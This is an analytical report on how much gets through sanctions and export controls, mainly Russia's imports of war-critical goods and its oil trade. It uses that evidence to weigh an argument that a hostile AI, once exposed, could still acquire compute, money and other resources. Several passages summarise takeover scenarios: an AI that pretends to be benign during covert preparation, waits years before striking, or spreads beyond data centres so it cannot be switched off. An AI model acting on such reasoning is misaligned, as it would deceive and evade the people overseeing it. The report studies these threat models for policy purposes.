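# Leakage through sanctions and export controls: can an exposed actor keep acquiring assets?

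## The question, the argument and how a leak is measured

Sanctions and export controls are the main means, short of war, by which governments try to keep money, goods and technology from a state, company or person they regard as a threat. The US Treasury was already administering sanctions against Great Britain before the War of 1812. In December 1950, after China had entered the Korean War, President Truman blocked all Chinese and North Korean assets under American jurisdiction. *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (OFAC, 2026), a guide from the Treasury office that runs American economic sanctions, describes both episodes. The Treasury's principal sanctions list grew from 912 people and organisations at the end of 2000 to 9,421 by October 2021, according to *Sanctions Primer* (Collins-Chase, 2023), a briefing for the US Congress.

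Leakage is whatever gets through sanctions and export controls despite being forbidden. Its size bears on whether an actor can still acquire what it needs once others know it is a threat. The evidence is richest on Russia's imports of war-critical goods, North Korea's trade and overseas labour under sanctions, stolen cryptocurrency, and AI chips smuggled into China. The question also comes up in writing about dangerous AI, because a system that humans had recognised as hostile would need computing power, money and services that others were trying to withhold.

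### Exposure and the controls that follow it

Exposure is the moment when others identify an actor as a threat and begin to act on that. If an intelligence service suspects a purchasing network but leaves it alone, the network has not been exposed and can go on buying as before. Exposure can also come in stages. Western governments restricted technology for Russia's oil and gas industry after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, but turned to the components of its weapons only after the full-scale invasion of 2022 (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026). Russia therefore had eight years' notice that a second round was possible. The source for this history, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, comes from the KSE Institute, a research body at the Kyiv School of Economics. CHP stands for common high priority items, the 50 types of war-critical goods that the sanctions coalition most wants to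 keep from Russia.

A control is any measure meant to close a window, which is a period in which the actor can acquire a particular kind of asset.

Financial sanctions apply to listed people. If an American bank finds that it holds money belonging to someone on OFAC's main list, it must freeze the money in a separate interest-bearing account. The listed person keeps legal title, but nobody may transfer or withdraw the money without OFAC's authorisation. A freeze therefore needs a bank, an exchange or some other body with the power to carry it out. Export controls restrict trade in particular items. American law lets the president restrict the export of dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses) and their re-export from one foreign country to another. Some of these rules also cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Collins-Chase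 notes that analysts disagree on whether export controls count as sanctions. The label makes little difference to a buyer who cannot get a machine tool, and this report uses "control" for both.

No control binds everyone. A third country is one that does not apply the control and through which goods or money can pass. Much leakage takes the form of diversion, in which a seller makes an apparently lawful sale and the goods then travel on to the forbidden destination. Risinger and colleagues point out that a war economy needs components in bulk, which requires ordinary distributors in jurisdictions that do not observe the rules. Diversion is also hard to see from outside, because coalition countries sell so many of the same goods to Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey for legitimate use that trade statistics cannot separate out the part that goes on to Russia.

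Secondary sanctions are the usual response to leakage through third countries. They penalise outsiders who deal with a sanctioned party, for instance by closing the accounts through which a foreign bank does business with American banks. The threat of them may have sharply reduced Russia's purchases from India. In an average month of 2023, Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million of electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras on the high priority list from India. In August 2024 it bought $137 million. The US deputy Treasury secretary had reportedly sent the Indian Banks' Association a thinly disguised threat in July, and by September the trade had fallen to $7 million. The timing is consistent with the threat having worked, although the trade was still growing in the month after the letter, and Risinger and colleagues attribute part of the fall to efforts by Moscow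 and Delhi to balance their trade. The Indian figures also don't show how much Russia then bought elsewhere.

To address the same problem, the European Union adopted an instrument in June 2023 that lets it ban exports of specific high-risk items to a country through which they have been reaching Russia, according to the European Commission. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine exposes how Russia still gets around EU sanctions* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the EU had placed direct restrictions on Kyrgyzstan over the risk of re-export, and that Ukraine's sanctions commissioner was pressing for wider use of the tool.

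### The argument and its rival

There is an argument about hostile AI that starts from cases like these. Writers tend to rely on it without setting it out, and it needs three premises:

1. Actors whom others have identified and put under controls usually go on acquiring what the controls deny them.
2. A capable AI system that people had identified as a threat would be at least as able to do so.
3. What got through would be enough for the system's aims.

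If all three hold, exposure would not prevent such a system from building up the means to do what it wants. The argument needs all three, and each can fail for a different reason.

With the word "usually", premise 1 makes a claim about everyone who has come under controls. A handful of famous leaks cannot settle that claim, because they are famous only because they leaked, and an actor that gave up when its suppliers refused to sell leaves no trade to study. "Go on acquiring" is also vague, since it covers both a buyer who still gets nineteen units in twenty and one who gets a single unit.

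*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), an analysis of defence policy, comes closest to stating premise 2 explicitly. It argues that economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force "may lose effect" once an uncontrolled AI system can replicate, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy. Two things weaken this as support for the premise. First, a system that has already secured its own computing power no longer needs the access that a control would deny, so the passage starts from a point at which the acquiring is largely over. Second, the passage is about deterrence, which works by threatening a penalty and so requires a target that takes penalties into account. Denial doesn't require this, because a buyer who never receives a chip lacks it whether or not they feared the penalty.

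The step from capability to access also needs its own defence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* assumes a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. The same doubt applies here, since a sanctioned state keeps advantages that do not depend on intelligence, such as territory and neighbours who want its trade. Where the system runs also matters. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes an optimistic case in which a rogue system has spread to only a few data centres, which responders can find and switch off, and a much harder case in which it has spread across personal computers. The paper also proposes strong identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work platforms. These checks would be controls in the same sense as those on states, and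 nobody knows how much would leak through them.

Premise 3 requires an amount and a date, and scenarios seldom include either. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outside observers might detect a loss of control over AI, lists what a power-seeking system would accumulate: computing power, labour, finance, energy and physical infrastructure. Controls may leak badly for one of these and hardly at all for another, and the scarcest could limit the rest.

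The rival inference from the same record is that controls are effective enough that an actor must acquire its assets before exposure. Some of Russia's behaviour fits this. Its imports of integrated circuits and similar top-priority items from the Netherlands ran at about $20 million a month in 2021, then jumped to $63 million in December, two months before the invasion. Risinger and colleagues read the jump as an apparent attempt to build a stockpile. A government sure of getting round the controls would have had less reason to stockpile. But this is one spike from one supplier country, and stockpiling is a cheap precaution for a state about to start a war. The spike is evidence of what Russian buyers feared, and the controls may have done less than they feared.

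The two inferences do not cover every possibility. Controls might cut off an actor's access to advanced chips but barely restrict its access to money, or they might slow it down for years without stopping it.

Which of them is closer to the truth matters for a common claim about hostile AI, that it would have to prepare in secret. The classic version is in chapter 6 of Bostrom's book. Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 8*, describes a phase of covert preparation, in which the system makes a long-term plan and pretends to be nice, followed by a phase of overt implementation. Others have kept that order. In the takeover story in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of what the US government could detect and respond to, the system makes its attempt once it has enough resources and influence to be confident of success. Yampolskiy's *A rogue superintelligence could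 wait decades before striking* extends the covert phase to years or decades, while the system consolidates its position against minimal opposition.

These accounts assume that being found out would seriously set the system back. If the rival inference is right, so are they: the system needs secrecy, and catching its preparations early goes most of the way to stopping it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) warns that a lack of detectable signs of a coming takeover would hamper preventive action, a worry that is most serious under the rival inference. If the three premises hold, secrecy is useful to the system but not essential. It could be discovered halfway through and carry on, and a warning would help only if it led people to the system itself. They would then still have to stop it. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains,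 the argument that people can always switch off a dangerous system assumes that they identify the activity in time, can trace it to components within their reach, and can interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Exposure meets at most the first of these conditions.

Hiding can be anything from a convenience to a necessity. An exposed buyer that still gets most of what it wants, late and at a high price, has some reason to hide, but one that gets only a twentieth has a much stronger reason. If the measurements are sound, evidence from sanctions can help show where in that range an actor falls.

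### What the measures mean

The central measure is the leakage rate:

leakage rate = quantity that still reaches the actor ÷ quantity it would have obtained without the control

The question is what the actor can acquire, so the headline measure should count all goods that serve the same purpose, including legal substitutes. A Chinese machine tool that a Chinese firm sells to Russia in line with Chinese law has not leaked through any country's export controls, but it replaces a German one. Counting it assumes that it works as well as the German tool, which is often uncertain.

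The denominator is what the actor would have bought without the control. Nobody can observe this, so researchers have to estimate it. The simplest estimate is what the actor bought before the control, but needs change. Risinger and colleagues found that Russia's imports of high-priority items fell by more than half in value. Because Russia's arms industry expanded enormously after 2022, that fall understates the gap between what Russia got and what it would have bought.

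A second approach is to compare changes in trade flows. *High-priority battlefield items and television sets* (Korhonen and Simola, 2024), a Bank of Finland study of technology exports to Russia, uses a difference-in-difference method. This method takes the change in one set of trade flows after an event, subtracts the change in a comparison set over the same period, and treats the remainder as the event's effect. The result depends on a suitable comparison set, which is hard to find when a war disturbs many trade flows at once.

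A third approach is to simulate the effects of different policies. SUERF's *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (2025), a brief from a European forum on money and finance, does this with a model of three trading countries that includes workarounds and countermeasures. In the model, targeted secondary sanctions impede Russia's imports of critical technologies. This agrees with the Indian episode, but the result is simulated and depends on how well the researchers calibrated the model.

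Some figures that look like leakage rates are counts of products. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, a brief from the French economics institute CEPII, find that suppliers in non-sanctioning countries have fully made up the loss for a third of sanctioned products and two thirds of strategic ones. On such a count, a product that recovered to 90% of its old level is treated the same as one that vanished, and a minor component counts as much as a vital one. Two thirds of strategic products can therefore be back at full supply while the total value of high-priority imports is down by more than half, particularly as the lists of strategic and high-priority goods may differ.

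The price premium is how much more the actor pays than other buyers do, so 0% is the same price and 100% is double. The difficulty is choosing which buyers to compare with. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) calculate the premium in two ways in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the second edition of the KSE Institute's series. Compared with China's other customers, Russia paid a premium on high priority goods from China that reached about 300% in 2025, or four times the price. Compared with what all other importers pay all exporters, the premium Russia paid across all its suppliers stayed below 50% for most of the war. Both figures are correct, but the larger one describes Russia's bargaining position with its main supplier, while the smaller one describes the extra cost of everything in the basket, including some large categories that Russia buys from non-Chinese suppliers at close to the world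 price or below it.

Export controls don't cause all of a price premium, either. Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021, perhaps because its industry wanted better versions of the same goods or bought in smaller lots.

The detection rate is the share of illicit flows that ever becomes known, often long after delivery, while the interception rate is the share of attempted flows that somebody stops before the actor can use them. Detection is higher because one arrest can uncover years of past shipments that are too late to stop. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling into China by a research institute that tracks AI trends, relies on this when it assumes that 25% of diverted chips come to light, with a plausible range from 10% to 80%. Estimators use such a rate to scale up from the cases they know. The true flow is 1.25 times the known one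 at 80% and ten times at 10%, so the estimate can vary eightfold across that range. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew partly on rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its database leaves out attempts known to have failed, so it can't be used to estimate the interception rate.

Finally, delay is the time a control adds before the asset arrives. Russia's imports of high priority items dropped to well under half their earlier level right after the invasion and partly recovered by late 2022, once Chinese supplies picked up. An annual average would hide that drop, although those months could matter most to an army short of parts or to anyone in a race.

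### An invented example

Suppose an actor used to buy 100 units of a component a year at a price of 1. Others identify it as a threat and impose controls. It now wants 120 units a year because it is preparing for a conflict. Suppliers in a third country ship it 55 in breach of the controls, customs officers seize 10 on the way, and 45 arrive. The actor pays 2 for each unit on delivery, while every other buyer still pays 1.

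| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage rate | 45 ÷ 120 | 37.5% |
| Interception rate | 10 ÷ 55 | 18% |
| Price premium | (2 − 1) ÷ 1 | 100% |
| Change in spending | from 100 to 45 × 2 = 90 | down 10% |
| Change in quantity | from 100 to 45 | down 55% |

The actor has lost more than half its supply, but an analyst who sees only the money would report that the controls have cut the trade by a tenth and have more or less failed. Leakage is 45% instead of 37.5% if last year's 100 units are the denominator, so ignoring the new need overstates the smugglers' success. If investigators later trace 9 of the 45 units that arrived, they will know of 19 of the 55 illicit units. That detection rate of 35% is nearly double the interception rate, even though the actor has kept all 9 traced units.

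Something close to this happened with ball bearings. Ma (2025), in *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, reported Bank of Finland research showing that the value of Chinese ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13%. The unit price therefore roughly doubled (1.76 / 0.87 ≈ 2.02). Judged by value alone, China seemed to be sending Russia more bearings, when it was sending fewer. Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, the research behind the report, take such price rises as strong evidence that sanctions limited Russia's access. If Russian factories had wanted fewer bearings, one would expect the price to fall along with the quantity, whereas a squeeze on supply raises the price as the quantity falls. The inference is therefore reasonable for ball bearings, though a switch to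 better, more expensive bearings could produce part of the same pattern.

Measuring volume directly is also difficult. Exporters report some goods by the piece and nearly all by weight, and Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that the heaviest or most numerous goods dominate any total. Adding a tonne of bearings to a tonne of processors does not give a useful figure. Value therefore remains the usual measure despite its faults, and a statement about leakage needs to name its unit.

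Suppose the actor in the example already had 60 units in store when it was exposed. In the first year it has 60 + 45 = 105 of the 120 units it wants, so the controls seem to do it almost no harm. In the second year the store is gone and it has only 45 units, although the leakage rate is 37.5% in both years.

That holds for things an actor uses up, such as missile parts, but durable machines accumulate. With the same figures for a durable machine, the actor holds 60 + 135 = 195 units after three years, compared with 60 + 360 = 420 without controls. Its stock is then 46% of what it would have been, although only 37.5% of each year's demand got through. AI chips are durable, and reports on them often give the smuggled part as a share of the stock. Epoch AI's median estimate puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of all the computing power China held at the end of 2025. This share differs from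 a leakage rate, because calculating a leakage rate would require an estimate of how many chips Chinese buyers would have bought without the controls. If an actor needs a fixed stock by a fixed date, the stock it held on the day of exposure and the time it took to get the first replacements can matter more than the yearly rate.

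## Russia's imports of war-critical goods: new suppliers at higher prices

Since 2022 Russia has kept importing the goods its arms industry needs, mostly from China, and has paid more for many of them than other buyers do. Researchers have better data on this case than on any other, but their estimate of how much Russia imported changed sharply in October 2026. The KSE Institute had previously found that the value of Russia's imports of high priority items fell by more than half for an extended period. Its newest estimate suggests that in 2023 these imports may have matched or exceeded their pre-war level.

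### The list and how researchers count the trade

The common high priority list sorts 50 types of goods into six tiers, and the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan use the same version.

| Tier | Goods | Why they are on the list, or how easily Russia can replace them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits (chips) | Critical to precision-guided weapons; Russia lacks its own production and few manufacturers exist |
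| 2 | Parts for wireless communication and satellite navigation, passive electronic components | Russia may make some, but prefers coalition goods |
| 3.A | Discrete electronic components, navigation equipment, digital cameras | A wider range of suppliers |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical parts and other mechanical components | Russian weapons contain them |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Needed to produce components and circuit boards |
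| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Crucial for high-precision manufacturing |

Russia stopped publishing product-level trade data in 2022, so researchers rebuild its imports from the exports to Russia that other countries report, known as mirror statistics. Korhonen and Simola (2024) used them to study technology goods. Risinger, Hilgenstock and Matvii Talalaievskyi take most of the figures in the KSE Institute's April 2026 tracker from UN Comtrade, the United Nations' trade database, and fill a gap for 2025 with Chinese customs data.

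The countries that report account for 97–98% of Russia's imports of all goods, but investigators suspect some of the countries that report late or not at all of passing on controlled goods. The United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level data, although an earlier KSE investigation found that about 5% of Russia's high priority imports came from there in 2023. Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024. Thailand's stop in February 2025, when its reported sales of these goods to Russia reached a record $32 million. A government that fears sanctions over such trade also has a reason to obscure it. According to the April tracker, its own method systematically undercounts circumvention.

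### What the reported trade shows

Reported sales from coalition countries collapsed. Sales from Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland, which had sold Russia the most, fell steeply straight after the invasion, while South Korea and Taiwan kept up meaningful sales until early 2023. China's share of the reported trade rose from about 25–30% before the war to 75–85%, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock's July tracker.

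China replaced the supply Russia had lost for some goods but not for others. Coalition countries and China each supplied about half of Russia's static converters, which change one form of electric current into another, in 2021. By 2023 Chinese goods had replaced nearly all the coalition's volume. For parts for transmission, radar and display modules, China's share rose from 39% to 81%, but the value of its sales fell by more than half, so total reported trade in these parts shrank to less than a quarter of its former size (39 ÷ 2 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 24% at most).

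Russia found suppliers of bearings and optical parts beyond China, buying far more from Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. According to the April tracker, imports in this tier probably fell little. But the new supply did not always last. Malaysia's monthly sales peaked at $20 million in August 2024, then stayed below $1 million for most of 2025.

Machine tools are the only tier in which reported imports grew. Before the war, Russia bought the vast majority of its computer-controlled machines from coalition countries, which include the world's leading producers. As its arms factories expanded in 2022 and 2023, it turned to Chinese makers, and by 2025 it was paying them nearly four times what their other customers paid. Because the tracker measures imports in dollars, higher prices can raise the reported total even when Russia buys fewer machines.

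Russia also kept importing coalition-made machine tools after the sanctions began. KSE Institute's earlier report, *Challenges of export controls enforcement*, found that Russia's imports of these tools from its most important Western suppliers reached $292 million in the first ten months of 2023, a third more than before the sanctions. Germany, South Korea and Taiwan accounted for over 82% of that. Machine tools last for many years, so a delay of a year or two in stopping these imports gave Russia capacity that later controls could not take back. Circumvention has continued since then. In 2026 the European Union put 60 organisations under tighter export restrictions, including some in third countries that had helped Russia get round the controls on machine tools and microelectronics.

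### What the reported trade misses

In October 2026 the KSE Institute compared official export statistics with records of individual import transactions and found the largest gap in Hong Kong. Hong Kong's recorded exports of high priority goods to Russia have more than halved since the invasion, while the estimated flow may have roughly doubled (KSE Institute, *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume*, 2026). For chips and the other electronics in tiers 1, 2 and 3.A, the transaction records indicate amounts three to four times the official figures.

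With the missing trade included, total imports in 2023 may have matched or exceeded the pre-war level before declining in 2024. China remains the largest supplier, but its share is 50–70%, depending on the month. The institute estimates the possible undercount at $5–6 billion for Hong Kong and $6–7 billion for China, compared with less than $1 billion for coalition countries. Nearly all of the possible undercount for China is in chips, the only category in which estimated imports have consistently exceeded the pre-war level.

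The October estimate reverses one of the institute's earlier findings. In April its researchers concluded that chips were the goods Russia struggled most to replace. Hong Kong had become the leading reported source, but its monthly sales hardly made up for the lost Dutch supplies alone. By July, Hong Kong had taken over the coalition's volumes in two important categories, processors and other integrated circuits. Risinger and Hilgenstock suggested that most of what arrived might still be coalition-made products routed through Hong Kong. If the October estimate is right, the controls did least to reduce the quantity of the goods with the highest enforcement priority.

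Hong Kong is well placed for such a trade. It is one of the world's largest chip exporters, mainly because it re-exports chips made elsewhere, and shipments to Russia are hard to pick out among the rest.

The October estimate also relies on incomplete records. Researchers used to get comprehensive Russian customs records through unofficial channels, but the April tracker warned that these were no longer complete after 2023. According to The Insider, Russian customs officers stopped entering many product categories in the central import database in 2025. The estimate for 2023 therefore rests on the best records, while part of the apparent decline in 2024 could come from missing records.

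Some evidence supports a high figure. According to Re:Russia, Russia's imports of dual-use goods fell 50% in the first months of the war, then recovered in the second half of 2022, which kept critical components for the arms industry at pre-war levels. Its account also suggests that Russia's rush to buy before the invasion went well beyond the spike in Dutch chips. Dual-use imports averaged $2.2 billion a month from January to September 2021, rose through the autumn and doubled in December. Ukrinform's *Russia receives about 60% of critical components for defense industry from China* reports that Ukraine's sanctions envoy, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, also put stockpiling first when he explained how Russia still had these goods. The stock would have supplied factories through the months when imports were lowest, so it is hard to tell how much the drop hurt them.

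Both the old estimate and the new one compare imports with what Russia bought before the war, rather than with what it wants to buy now, so neither is a leakage rate. Suppose that Russian factories wanted 50% more than in 2021. Imports at half the old level would then mean a leakage rate of 33%, and imports at the old level 67%. If the comparison is in dollars, higher prices lower the rate further. With prices up by 40%, the old spending buys 71% of the old quantity, and the rate is about 48%. The 50% growth in demand is an invented number, but the calculation shows how Russia could spend as much as before the war and still be short of parts.

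### China as the main supplier

By any of these numbers, an exposed state kept getting a large share of what others tried to deny it, which supports the weaker form of the first premise in the argument about hostile AI. But much of Russia's success came from having a neighbour that makes many of the same goods, does not apply the controls and is willing to sell.

Russia depends on China far more than China depends on Russia. Ma cites estimates that China provides half of Russia's imports, while Russia takes 3% of China's exports. *China's Support for Russia* (Deryugina and Shepotylo, 2026), a brief by two economists who want Europe to press Beijing harder, puts China's share of Russian imports close to 60%. Russians involved seem to see the dependence similarly. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) cites a person close to the Russian government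 who thought that the country could not have built any missiles if China had withheld its technology, and another source who complained that China sometimes stops payments and sometimes takes advantage.

There is little sign that China is pulling back as a supplier. Trade between the two countries shrank in 2025, but China's exports to Russia in the first half of 2026 rose more than 20% from a year earlier, to $61 billion, according to *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. That total covers all goods, so it may not reflect what arms factories received.

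### Goods through Kazakhstan and other neighbours

Many suspect that coalition goods were rerouted to Russia through its neighbours. Kazakhstan, for example, shares a customs union with Russia through the Eurasian Economic Union, so goods that enter one member can move to another with few checks.

Some sanctioned EU goods appear to reach Russia through third countries, but too few to account for the lost trade. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found that EU exports to Russia fell around 80% more steeply for sanctioned goods than for others, while exports of sanctioned goods to three countries in the Caucasus and Central Asia rose by an extra 30%. Because those markets are small, the increase was a small fraction of what the EU had stopped selling to Russia directly, although it could be large for particular products. The KSE Institute also finds little evidence of large-scale diversion through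 the customs union. Where it does find signs of diversion, Kazakhstan is the most common destination.

Network equipment is the clearest example. According to Risinger and Hilgenstock, it accounted for almost all the growth in coalition exports of tier 2 goods to the customs union, and Sweden, the United States and Latvia drove that growth. The Netherlands, previously Russia's main supplier of network equipment, shows no such shift. More generally, the smaller economies near Russia, such as the Baltic states and Finland, had depended most on selling it these goods, and they were the slowest to cut ties and the quickest to redirect exports to the customs union.

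Customs records that identify a product's maker, as well as the country that shipped it, could show how much of the replacement was coalition-made. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) combines Russian customs data with company accounts, rail shipments and government contracts. The banned goods made up 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. Imports of the sanctioned varieties fell by 62%, where a variety means one product from one country, such as bearings from Germany. The remaining 38% is not a leakage rate, because Russia could replace a German bearing with a Chinese one.

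In *Sanctions against Russia worked… sort of*, an investor's commentary on the paper, Klement reports that about two thirds of the replacement goods were coalition products rerouted through friendly neighbours. If so, diversion matters more than it appears to in the KSE trackers. But the paper covers all kinds of sanctioned goods, from vehicles to components, and most of them are not on the high priority list.

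### What the price studies measure

A control can hurt a buyer by raising the prices it pays, even if it can still get its supplies. Korhonen and Simola tested whether coalition sanctions raised the prices that countries that had not joined them charged Russia. A simple before-and-after comparison could not isolate this effect, because Russia's import prices could also have risen for other reasons, such as worldwide inflation or the cost of moving goods and money into a country at war.

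Korhonen and Simola describe their two-step method in a seminar summary. They first used exports to Russia from all countries to check whether prices of sanctioned goods had risen more than those of other goods, since freight or payment problems should affect both groups. For China and Turkey, they then also compared prices to Russia with the same country's prices to other destinations. This removes the effect of, for example, a worldwide shortage of bearings, which would raise prices for every customer. Any remaining increase is specific to sanctioned goods sold to Russia.

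Ma reports that, across all suppliers, sanctioned goods ended up 40% more expensive than other goods. The gap was larger for China, where the price of controlled goods sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for a comparison group. Press accounts disagree on whether that group is sanctioned goods from other supplier countries (Ma) or similar Chinese goods sold elsewhere (The Moscow Times). The second reading fits the study's design and means that Russia's price rose by about 72% relative to what China's other customers paid (1.87 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 1.72). In Turkey the mark-up for Russian buyers was 25–55%. The price of Chinese ball bearings doubled, and that of tapered roller bearings nearly quadrupled.

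The KSE Institute's premiums look very different, and all of these figures can be right because they answer different questions.

| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| About 300% (2025) | The price Russia pays China with the price China's other customers pay |
| Below 50% (most of the war) | The price Russia pays all its suppliers with the price all other importers pay |
| 87% against 9% (2021–2024) | The rise in China's price to Russia with the rise in its price to other countries |
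| 40% | The price of sanctioned goods sold to Russia with the price of other goods |

An invented example shows how the first two can both be true. China sells a component to other customers for $40, while the world average price, which includes expensive Western makers, is $100. Russia pays China $160, which is 300% more than China's other customers pay but only 60% above the world average. If Russia buys three fifths of its units from China and the rest elsewhere at $90, it pays an average of $132, or 32% above the world average.

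The Finnish figure measures a change since 2021, while the KSE premium measures a gap at one moment. A relative rise of 72% would bring Russia's price to four times the normal price only if Russia was already paying about 2.3 times the normal price in 2021. KSE does find that Russia paid China a premium before the war, which could explain part of the difference. KSE also covers only the 50 high priority types of goods and weights them by quantity, so cheap goods sold in large numbers count most. The Finnish result covers a wider range of sanctioned goods and, according to Ma, is a median.

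Any of these price rises could be partly due to a switch to better goods. Russia's import price index rose by 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022, but Emlinger and Lefebvre found that its new sources were cheaper ones, so a switch to costlier supplier countries does not explain the rise, at least for imports as a whole. If the cheaper goods were also worse, the price indices understate what Russia lost. *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention* (Lefebvre, 2026) links the price rise partly to higher logistics costs, so not all of the extra cost was profit for the sellers. It also concludes that non-sanctioning countries offset much of the lost volume. Korhonen and Simola found that some countries also raised prices on goods that were not under sanctions, so comparing sanctioned with unsanctioned goods understates the total cost to Russia.

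In the July tracker, the premium on Chinese goods was smallest for chips and the other electronics in tier 2, and near 300% for machine tools. This fits the October revision, since one would expect a small premium if chips were getting through in quantity. The support is weak, because the prices come from the same official reports that appear to miss much of the chip trade.

Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about what caused the premiums, and they warn that the results depend heavily on how one treats outliers and adds up unlike goods. Their main calculation uses only trade recorded by the piece, about 76% of the total value. They saw no immediate jump in the Chinese premium after the United States threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions in December 2023. The premium across all suppliers appears to have fallen in 2025, which could mean Russia's position was improving, although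 the institute says this needs further investigation.

### Western parts in Russian weapons

Kuzio describes in *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions* how Ukrainian investigators regularly find coalition-made components in Russian missiles, drones and aircraft. These finds prove that coalition parts reached Russia, but they provide little evidence of when or how many. Vlasiuk gave a recently built Kh-101 cruise missile as an example of Russia's continuing but limited access to components from partner countries, though some of those components could have come from a pre-war stockpile.

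Russian arms makers also use foreign equipment. KSE Institute (2026) has identified 157 machines from the Japanese maker DMG Mori Seiki in Russian arms production, and found a Swedish firm's compressors at a plant that makes Kh-59 missiles. Such equipment can run for decades, and Russia could have bought much of it lawfully.

The KSE Institute works in Ukraine and recommends tighter controls, which could bias its findings in either direction, since evidence that controls work supports keeping them and evidence of leaks supports strengthening them. However, its October revision weakened its own headline finding, and the official figures behind the first two trackers are public. The Finnish price study, from a central bank in another coalition country, also found that the controls had a real effect.

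### The fall in parallel imports

The fall in Russia's parallel imports does not by itself show that the leaks are closing. Parallel imports are genuine branded goods imported without the trademark owner's permission. The Russian government legalised them in March 2022, after many Western companies had left, and phones and cosmetics came in this way from sellers in other countries. From January to November 2025 these imports were worth $20.9 billion, down 45% from $37.9 billion a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025*.

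Russia's own decisions explain much of the fall. In 2025 the government removed cosmetics and perfumes from "unfriendly" countries from the list of permitted goods, and it planned to drop clothing and electronics. President Putin also ordered tighter checks on goods arriving through Kazakhstan, and by November up to 10% of Russia's imports were stuck at that border. TASS's *Russian government extends parallel import mechanism through 2026* reports the industry ministry's explanation that producers from Russia and friendly countries had replaced Western brands. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Illusion of stability* is much more pessimistic about Russia's trade but also identifies Russian regulation as the key factor.

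Russia was still tightening import controls in July 2026, bringing in stricter product certification to curb grey imports and raise revenue, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Online Sellers Seek New Workarounds as Moscow Tightens Import Controls* (2026). Parallel imports totalled $23.1 billion in 2025 and about $12.2 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to Kommersant's *Минпромторг допустил сокращение параллельного импорта в 2026 году на 11%*. The newspaper adds that a fall in value does not measure the fall in physical volume, because complicated routes raise the final price.

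Many of the scheme's goods are consumer products whose makers chose to leave Russia, and the Russian government narrowed the scheme because it thought the country needed it less. A foreign control that stopped chips at the border would instead reduce Russia's supply against its will. The 45% fall therefore cannot be used as an interception rate or as a measure of any drop in Russia's access to war-critical goods.

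## Russian oil and payments: what repeated tightening does

To buy a bearing or a chip abroad, Russia needs foreign currency, much of which it earns from oil, and a bank that will move the money. Western governments have therefore restricted its oil sales and payments as well as its purchases, and have tightened the oil and payment controls repeatedly since 2022. These rounds of tightening are good evidence of how long a control hurts before its target finds a way round it, and whether a further control hurts again.

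The coalition wanted Russia to keep exporting oil, so that world prices stayed down, but to earn less from each barrel. Export volume is therefore a poor measure of success. Russia exported 6% more crude in the year to February 2026 than before the invasion, according to an analysis by CREA, a Finnish think tank that tracks the trade, reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026). A better measure is the discount, the gap between the price of Urals, Russia's main export blend, and that of Brent, the North Sea benchmark. The discount was less than $4 a barrel three days before the invasion, according to Aris's *How oil price discounts became a barometer of the sanction's effectiveness* (2025).

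### The price cap and the shadow fleet

On 5 December 2022 the EU stopped buying most seaborne Russian crude, and the G7 countries' price cap took effect. Western companies could still insure and ship Russian crude to buyers elsewhere if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. The EU had first planned to ban those services outright. Officials dropped that plan because British and EU firms took part in an estimated 85–90% of Russian oil trades, and a sudden loss of Russian supply could have pushed Brent above $130, as Russia Matters explains.

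The discount had peaked before either measure began. It reached $32 in the second quarter of 2022, when many Western buyers were already refusing Russian oil, and $30 in early 2023, according to Re:Russia. It then settled at $10–15 once ships outside Western control had taken over much of the trade, according to CEPA's *The British and US Sanctions That Quietly Aren't*.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap* (Kilian, Rapson and Schipper, 2024) separates the effect of sanctions from that of the world oil price. It compares Russia's oil revenue with an estimate of what Russia would have earned by exporting its January 2022 volume at a price that moved with Brent. Revenue was already 36% below this estimate in mid-2022. After the formal embargo and cap began, the shortfall averaged only 7 percentage points more than in November 2022. American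 officials had cited a fall of about 40% in Russia's oil revenue as evidence that the cap was working, but part of that fall came from cheaper oil worldwide.

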